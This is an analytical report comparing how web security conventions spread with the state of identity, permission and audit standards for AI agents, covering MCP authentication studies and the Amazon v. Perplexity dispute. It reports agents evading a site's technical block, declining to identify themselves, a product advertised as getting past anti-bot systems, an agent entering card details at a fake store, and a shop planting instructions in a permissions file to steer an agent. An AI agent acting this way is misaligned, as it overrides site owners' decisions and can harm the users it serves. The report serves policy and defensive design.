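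| Early adopters benefit alone | Largely, since any site could add it for visitors whose browsers supported it | Yes, each browser maker could protect its own users |
| Free of restrictions | Yes, Netscape promised to charge no royalties | Yes |
| Open specification | Standard in 1999 | Standard in 2011 |
| Good technical design | Mixed, SSL 2.0 had flaws | Mixed, cookies follow different limits |

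Online shops adopted TLS quickly because a certificate brought them customers who would trust them with a card number. Bloggers would have paid about as much to protect readers who hadn't asked for protection, so TLS stayed in the minority for two decades, until Let's Encrypt and the hosting companies removed most of the cost. The same-origin policy never had this problem because browsers applied it to every page without website owners having to do anything.

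### Did open standards cause the success?

Open standards can't have caused the initial success of either convention. SSL was in the leading browser four years before the IETF published TLS 1.0, and browsers had followed the same-origin policy for about sixteen years before Barth's standard. Thaler and Aboba found the same order in many of their cases, including HTTP, which succeeded before it went through the IETF. Let's Encrypt had also issued more than half a billion certificates before the IETF standardised ACME, its protocol for requesting them, in 2019.

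SSL also offers something close to a controlled comparison. The protocol authenticates servers with certificates and lets visitors identify themselves the same way. Both features were in the same specification, under the same terms and in the same browsers, but only server certificates became universal. Visitors to ordinary websites kept typing passwords. Openness can't explain this difference, since both features were equally open. Fox blames the enormous cost of issuing a certificate to every user, and "political wrangling" over who should be allowed to issue them.

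DANE, an open IETF standard from 2012, lets a site publish its keys in the domain name system. It could have reduced the need for certificate authorities, but as of 2019 no major browser supported it. Aas and colleagues explain that neither sites nor browser makers benefit from adopting DANE until the other group does. Let's Encrypt avoided this problem by persuading IdenTrust, an authority that browsers already trusted, to vouch for its certificates, so they worked in nearly every browser from the first day.

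Openness mattered at a later stage. Microsoft would almost certainly not have built its browser around a protocol that Netscape controlled, and without the IETF as a neutral body, the web might have ended up with SSL for one browser and PCT for the other. Royalty-free terms also let anyone write server software, and eventually let a nonprofit become a certificate authority. According to Fox, however, Netscape lost its commercial reason to improve SSL once the IETF owned it, and by 2002 the design had barely changed since 1996.

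### Three open standards that stalled

The W3C recommended the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) in 2002. A website would describe its use of personal data in a machine-readable form, and the browser would compare the description with the user's preferences. Among major browsers, only Internet Explorer made much use of P3P, relying on a short version of the policy to decide which cookies to block. The browser couldn't check whether the policy was true, and it didn't require a real one. In 2012 Microsoft complained that Google was getting its cookies accepted by sending a line of text that said it was not a P3P policy. The W3C has since declared the standard obsolete.

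Do Not Track was much simpler. The browser added a short header to each request, asking the site not to track the user. By 2012 all the major browsers could send it, but the companies that received it made money from tracking and were free to ignore it, and most did. The W3C's working group closed in January 2019 without producing a finished standard. A later signal, Global Privacy Control, asks for something similar and is backed by law in California, where the retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million in 2022 to settle a case that was partly about ignoring it. Its header is about as simple as Do Not Track's, and the main difference is that a regulator can punish a company for ignoring it.

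Content Security Policy, the list that tells browsers where a page may load scripts from, has failed less obviously. Browsers enforce it strictly, but each site has to write its own policy, and most sites write bad ones. In *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!*, Weichselbaum et al. (2016) searched pages from more than a billion host names and found policies on about 1.7 million of them, fewer than one in 500. An attacker who had found a place to inject a script could bypass 94.72 percent of the distinct policies.

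Sites often wrote policies that allowed too much. If a policy allows scripts from a large host that serves files for thousands of customers, an attacker may find something on that host that will run the attacker's code. HITB's *We Broke all CSPs and You Won't Believe What Happened Next!*, the summary of a later talk about the research, reports that lists of allowed hosts alone made 75.81 percent of policies bypassable. The researchers recommended putting a fresh random value on each approved script, so that the browser ignores any script without it. *Complex Security Policy*, by Roth, Barron and colleagues, traces the policies of 10,000 popular sites through the Internet Archive and describes a long struggle to deploy them. Some lists included misspelled or expired domains, which an attacker could register.

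All three had open specifications and support in at least one major browser. They differed from HTTPS and the same-origin policy in who had to do the work and what happened to those who didn't.

| Convention | Who paid | Who benefited | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-origin policy | Browser makers | Users and the sites they log in to | The browser, on every page |
| HTTPS after 2015 | Let's Encrypt's sponsors, hosting companies, larger sites | Visitors, and sites that wanted new browser features | Browser makers, in stages |
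| P3P | Websites | Visitors | Internet Explorer could block cookies but not check claims |
| Do Not Track | Advertisers and the sites they fund | Users | Nobody, without a law |
| Content Security Policy | Each site's developers | The site and its visitors | The browser, but only as far as the site's own policy goes |

Enforcement also depends on what a browser can observe. Chrome can tell whether a connection is encrypted without relying on the site's claims, so Google could label unencrypted pages and later warn users about them. But no browser can see what a company does with personal data after receiving it, so browser makers had no reliable way to identify and punish sites that broke their P3P promises or ignored Do Not Track.

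Browsers can detect a missing or weak Content Security Policy, and the researchers found most of the weak policies with automatic checks. But if Chrome warned people about every site without a sound policy, the warning would appear on nearly the whole web. Browser makers no longer had this problem with HTTPS by 2020, because most sites already used it.

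## How far agent standards have got, and who enforces them

The organisations writing rules for AI agents have produced many drafts but very few finished standards. Rules can spread before they are standardised, as SSL and the same-origin policy did, so it matters more whether some company or government can get agents and websites to follow them.

### Who is writing the rules

Much of the work on identity is happening at the IETF, where the Web Bot Auth group wants automated visitors to be able to prove which company or product they belong to. *WG Action*, the notice announcing the group, says that websites want to manage their resources and may want to serve automated visitors differently, and that both sides want protection from impersonators. The group is working from the signing protocol by Meunier and Major.

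The IETF's OAuth group, which handles permissions, is finishing OAuth 2.1, an update of the framework that lets an agent use a customer's account without the password. The draft had reached revision 15 by early 2026, according to IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth) Internet Drafts*. A group called WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi System Environments) gives each running program a credential tied to a cryptographic key. According to IETF meeting notes from July, its credentials draft was in a last round of comments, and its authors hoped to finish before IETF 127, the November meeting in San Francisco.

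AUDIT (Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability) is a proposal for finding out afterwards what went wrong. Suppose an agent passes the grocery errand to a subagent, and six gift cards turn up on the bill. The grocer and the two agents' operators may each have a log, but nobody can easily combine the logs. IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), a draft from May, describes a shared audit trail from the user's request through each delegation to the final action.

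In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked the IETF that month for a session on the idea. Thomas Fossati, a participant, objected that it overlapped considerably with WIMSE, OAuth and other work (quoted in IETF, *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*, 2026). The IETF declined the request in July, but AUDIT got a session at IETF 127, Flanagan reports. Such sessions help the IETF decide whether to form a working group.

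The Decentralized Identity Foundation is working on both identity and permission for agents. In March 2026 the identity verification company Vouched donated a framework to the foundation, now called KYA-OS (Know Your Agent Operating System). Each agent gets a decentralised identifier, a name that its holder controls with a cryptographic key, and signed credentials record what a person has delegated to the agent. A grocer could check these without a prior arrangement with the agent's company.

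The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) describes three levels of KYA-OS. The lowest works with existing login systems, the second adds the new identifiers and a way to revoke permissions, and the third adds permanent audit records. Vouched demonstrated the framework to a W3C community group in April, according to W3C's *CCG Atlantic 2026-04-07* (2026).

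| Body | Problem it addresses | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| IETF, Web Bot Auth | Which company sent a request | Draft |
| IETF, OAuth | What a user has allowed an agent to do | Token Exchange finished, OAuth 2.1 a draft |
| IETF, WIMSE | Which running program is calling | Draft, close to finished in July |
| IETF, AUDIT | Who delegated what to whom | Proposal |
| W3C | How browser security should treat agents | Discussion |
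| Linux Foundation | Names for agents (Agent Name Service) | Drafts, with working software |
| FIDO Alliance | How users approve what agents buy | Working group with two donated designs |
| OpenID Foundation | How existing logins can cope with agents | Published analysis |
| Decentralized Identity Foundation | Identity and delegation together (KYA-OS) | In development |
| NIST, the US standards agency | Identity guidance for federal agencies | Guidance that doesn't bind private websites |

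Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, found less direct duplication between the two bodies' work than one might expect. There is more overlap when the work of other bodies is included. Web Bot Auth, the Agent Name Service, DNSid and KYA-OS all offer a way to identify who is behind an agent, and OAuth, KYA-OS and the payment designs all record what a customer has permitted.

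Several of the designs also build on what their sponsors sell. Constantin notes that the company behind DNSid runs domain-name registries. Like GoDaddy, it wants to use domain names to identify agents.

The finished standards are mostly general tools that weren't written for web agents, such as HTTP Message Signatures, OAuth's Token Exchange and the W3C's formats for decentralised identifiers and signed credentials. The IETF doesn't normally publish a standard until the documents it relies on are ready, so some drafts also have to wait for others. The Web Bot Auth protocol, for example, relies on an OAuth draft about how programs describe themselves, according to the IETF's list of the protocol's references.

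### How many agents sign their requests

Nobody appears to have published what share of agent traffic carries a valid signature. The most likely source would be a content delivery network, a company whose servers carry and filter traffic for many websites. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* and Akamai both describe checking signatures for customers, so both companies could probably calculate the share on their own networks.

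The existing traffic figures measure other things. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* reports that more than half of internet traffic is now non-human, but this includes crawlers that collect pages for search engines and AI training. Fortune (2026) cites a report by HUMAN Security, which sells protection against bots. The report found that traffic from agents that click links and fill out forms had grown by 7,851 percent in a year. Growth that fast usually means the starting level was tiny, and training crawlers still made up 67.5 percent of AI-driven traffic.

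*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 agent products, of which only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Seven published a stable name and a list of IP addresses that websites could check. Six presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers on home or local connections.

Other companies may have started signing since then. One product in 30 could also account for a large share of the traffic, just as a few big sites dominated the HTTPS figures.

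### How many tool servers require a login

The evidence on tool servers is better. Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024. An MCP server gives an agent tools, such as one for searching a customer database, so the agent doesn't have to click through web pages.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues searched for remote MCP servers using FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected systems (*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, May 2026). They sent an opening MCP message to 28,715 candidates, and 7,973 responded as MCP servers. They sorted these 7,973 by how each checks who is calling.

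| What the server requires | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| A fixed token or key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

The first row probably overstates the danger, because most of the open servers the researchers inspected were tests or demonstrations. But one let anyone look up more than 5,000 records from a company's customer database, including names, phone numbers and physical addresses.

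Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers with OAuth in detail and found at least one flaw in each. Many of the flaws could expose private data or let an attacker take over an account. They could test only servers that let new programs register automatically, so the result may not hold for other servers with OAuth.

*Exposed by Design* (August 2026) reports that 380 of the 414 servers its researchers audited, or 91.8 percent, lacked OAuth, compared with about 70 percent in the larger study. The two studies used different samples, and neither weighted servers by how many people use them. *Exposed by Design* also found that some fixed tokens were empty or easy to guess, so a server that nominally required a token could be as exposed as an open one.

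Hosting companies may matter as much here as they did for HTTPS. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (September 2026) compared servers on the hosting platform Smithery with servers elsewhere. None of the Smithery servers could be used without logging in, while 35 percent of the others could. Smithery puts all its customers' servers behind a gateway that requires an OAuth token, so individual developers don't have to set up authentication themselves. The comparison is small, though, since the 35 percent was only seven servers, which implies a total of about 20 outside Smithery.

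MCP's own specification seems to have had less effect. Its first version required no authentication. A March 2025 revision made OAuth 2.1 mandatory for authentication over the web, but more than a year later Zhou and colleagues reported that servers using fixed tokens or keys were nearly as common as those using OAuth.

The number of websites that publish rules for agents seems to be another gap, since no count of them appears to be available.

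### Who could make signing the default

Signing takes little work for an agent's company, which has to publish its keys and add a few headers to each request. Content delivery networks can check the signatures for their customers. The benefit is less certain, because it depends on how websites treat agents that don't sign. If a grocer serves every visitor alike, the company gains nothing from signing. Signing may even hurt the company, since the grocer can now recognise its agent and block it.

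Browser makers solved a similar problem with HTTPS by penalising sites that didn't use it, and website owners could avoid the penalties with a free certificate. A penalty for missing signatures would instead fall on visitors, and could affect people who aren't using an agent, because ordinary browsers don't sign their requests either.

Several kinds of organisation have some leverage, but each can refuse different things.

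| Party | What it can refuse | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Browser makers | Risky actions by their own agents | Cannot make a grocer check anything |
| Content delivery networks | Requests to their customers' sites | Have to guess which unsigned requests come from agents |
| Payment networks | Payments without proof of the customer's approval | Have no say until the agent tries to pay |
| Large retailers | Orders from agents they haven't approved | May prefer to have no outside agents at all |
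| Governments | Purchases from suppliers that ignore a standard, or fines | Slow, and limited to their own territory |

Content delivery networks are best placed to make websites check signatures, much as hosting companies were best placed to spread certificates. Zyte, which sells web scraping services, detected a named anti-bot service on 18.5 percent of the landing pages in its dataset. Cloudflare accounted for 75.9 percent of those detections, which puts its filter on roughly one page in seven. The share of sites that filter bots is probably higher, because Zyte couldn't detect systems that companies had built in-house.

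Where money is involved, payment networks have the better incentive to enforce agent standards. They handle the disputes when an agent buys the wrong thing, and software can detect a missing permission as easily as Chrome can detect a missing certificate. If card companies made shops bear the loss on any agent's order that lacked a signed permission, shops would have a strong reason to ask for one. This rule wouldn't stop an agent from leaking a customer's address, because a leak involves no payment.

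A government could first require agent standards on its own websites, as the US government did with HTTPS in 2015. NIST's identity guidelines would be a natural basis for that requirement.

### The dispute over gatekeeping

Websites already try to sort good bots from bad ones, so supporters of signing argue that sites should at least do it accurately. Mark Nottingham made this case at an IETF meeting in July 2025 (IETF 2025, minutes). At the same meeting, Meunier said that websites ask Cloudflare to allow or block certain traffic, but Cloudflare can't truly identify the bots.

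The Web Bot Auth group met again in Montréal in November, and several participants questioned whether it should be doing this work at all. The chairs set aside the detailed proposals to discuss the purpose of the project. The IETF (2025) minutes record a range of objections:

- Daniel Gillmor imagined a bot run by Consumer Reports, the US product-testing organisation, that wants to see the prices an anonymous shopper would see. If the bot has to identify itself, the shop can show it different prices or block it.
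- Alissa Cooper asked whether sites really care who runs a bot or only how it behaves, and called identity a poor proxy for reputation. Cooper expected commercial companies to be fine and worried about well-meaning operators with few resources.
- Eric Rescorla wanted to protect anonymous browsing, and suggested looking for ways to defend sites against heavy traffic without singling out particular bots.
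- Brian Campbell thought that certificates for visitors, which TLS already supports, would be less costly.

Gillmor also expected bad bots to keep evading detection whatever the group did, and argued that signing would then mainly provide "a fast lane for well-resourced providers". Nottingham, though a supporter, accepted that a few bots could come to dominate as they built up reputations. Earlier in the meeting, Meunier had conceded that the proposal jumped to a solution, but said it was also meant to get fair access to the internet for bots, whose traffic patterns differ.

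To qualify for Cloudflare's signed-agent programme, an agent must comply with Cloudflare's policy and generally act at the direction of a user. The agent or the platform it runs on must also sign the agent's requests in a way that Cloudflare can verify. Anyone can implement the signing protocol, but Cloudflare decides which agents meet the policy, and it filters traffic for a large part of the web.

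This resembles the browser makers' power over certificate authorities, but browser makers apply that power to a few dozen companies under published rules. A programme for agents would have to judge thousands of developers, including individuals. Akamai describes a somewhat looser arrangement, in which it validates the signature and each customer chooses whether to allow, challenge, delay or block the agent. Even so, most small sites will probably keep their network's default setting.

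Rescorla and Barnes (2026) have since proposed an alternative in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*. It would let a site separate wanted from unwanted traffic, and limit how many requests it accepts, without tying any request to a particular sender. The group set aside 40 minutes each for this proposal and the signing protocol on its July agenda (IETF, 2026). In September it adopted the signing protocol as a working draft.

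The two proposals suit different stages of the grocery errand. While an agent is only reading recipes or comparing prices, the site mostly needs to limit the load on its servers, and an anonymous system could do that without letting the shop hide its prices from Consumer Reports. By the time the agent places an order, the customer has already logged in, so asking for proof of the customer's permission doesn't make the customer any less anonymous.

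Neither proposal would stop an operator who ignores it. *FP-Agent* (2026), a study of how to recognise agents by technical traces, argues that voluntary systems such as Web Bot Auth are ineffective because not all browsing agents identify themselves. The criticism is right about blocking bad agents, but a signature can still help an honest agent prove who it is.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

In the best-known legal dispute over agents, Amazon told Perplexity, before it released its Comet browser, that its AI products could not use the Amazon store, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). Amazon also wanted Perplexity's agent to identify itself, but Perplexity then declined to send a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the agent.

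According to PPC Land, Amazon says that it put up a technical barrier on August 19, 2025, and that Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded it within 24 hours. In October, Amazon's lawyer accused Perplexity of persistently refusing to operate transparently (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*). Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law.

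A district judge sided with Amazon on March 9, 2026, and ordered Perplexity to stop using agents to access Amazon's systems. The appeals court suspended the order while it considered the case, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026).

On August 4, the Ninth Circuit overturned the order. The federal law punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges held that it was the user who accessed Amazon. Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that Comet runs on the user's computer. The agent sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and gets instructions back, but only the user's browser contacts Amazon.

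The digital rights group EFF, Firefox maker Mozilla and others supported Perplexity in the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute and the ACLU also urged the court to reject Amazon's reading of the law.

The decision is narrow, and the judges wrote that "we do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." Ropes & Gray point out that an agent might be treated differently if it ran on its company's servers and contacted Amazon from there. The court also left Amazon free to enforce its terms of service as a private contract.

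Amazon has taken that option. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on September 10. On September 21, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). The case is back before the district court, and that complaint is the latest reported step.

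The evening before, Amazon had started blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says the agent can use passwords without seeing them. Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should "operate openly" and respect a business's decision not to take part.

Amazon has some reason to worry about security, since Comet once entered a user's card details at a fake Walmart store. But Amazon also has a commercial interest in keeping agents out. Perplexity argues that Amazon is suppressing a rival that undermines its advertising, and Amazon has complained that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages.

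A signing standard wouldn't settle this dispute, because the companies disagree about who gets to decide whether a customer may use an agent. If Amazon can exclude agents by contract, a company that signs its agent's requests makes them easier for Amazon to block. Perplexity had a good reason not to identify its agent, and others will have the same reason until a court or a legislature limits what a shop may do with that identification.

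### Rules on websites or rules in the agent's software

Another choice is where to put the rules. Websites can publish them and rely on agents to follow them, or the agent's software can enforce its own rules without help from websites.

*Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) proposes that each site publish a file called agent-permissions.json, listing which parts of a page an agent may click or submit, how fast it may work, and when a person must confirm an action. A grocer could let agents search the catalogue freely but require a person to confirm every order.

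*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes that agents supply information too, through signed headers on each request that identify the agent, the person it represents and what that person has authorised. Sites that don't understand the headers could ignore them.

The IETF's AIPREF group is writing a related standard that would let publishers state whether AI systems may use their content for purposes such as training. Flanagan notes that the standard isn't designed to enforce those preferences, verify who a crawler is or check whether anyone complied. In April, the group still needed to make concrete progress outside its meetings in order to finish, according to the IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026).

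These plans share some of the weaknesses of P3P and Do Not Track. They have no effect on a site until the site writes a file, and an agent that ignores the file may face no consequences. Agents' record with existing rules isn't encouraging. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found no clear statement of how 16 of its 30 agents handle access controls such as robots.txt, the file in which sites ask crawlers to stay away from certain pages. One product, BrowserUse, is advertised as able to get past anti-bot systems.

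Websites can observe some violations, an advantage they lacked with P3P's privacy promises. A grocer's server can detect when a visitor sends requests too fast, but not whether a person approved an order, unless the order comes with something like a signed payment permission.

Rules in the agent's software are much easier to introduce. Chrome's lists of permitted sites, SOPGuard's pop-ups and INTACT's checks on individual buttons don't require any change to websites. A company can add them to its own product and protect its users better from the first day. This advantage, which the same-origin policy also had, is the best reason to expect these rules to spread first.

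However, these rules don't protect a grocer whose site is overrun by another company's badly behaved agent, and they can't prove to the grocer that a customer agreed to an order. The company that writes the rules can also relax them. Competition may push companies towards looser rules, at least until a serious theft, because a cautious agent abandons some tasks that a careless one would finish.

The software also lacks some information that only the site has. ceLLMate can let an agent fill a cart but not place an order only if someone has mapped which requests perform each action. The design allows a trusted third party to supply this map, so a browser maker could map the largest shops and let smaller ones write their own. Meng and colleagues' hand-made map of GitLab suggests that mapping sites by hand would be feasible for a few hundred popular sites but not for the whole web.

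If agents read files from websites, the browser should limit what a file can change. The proposed agent-permissions.json includes a field for guidelines in ordinary language, which a dishonest shop could use to tell the agent to choose the most expensive cheese. A safer browser would keep that field away from the model and have ordinary code read the rest. It would also apply a site's rule only if the rule made the agent more cautious, such as by adding a confirmation before payment.
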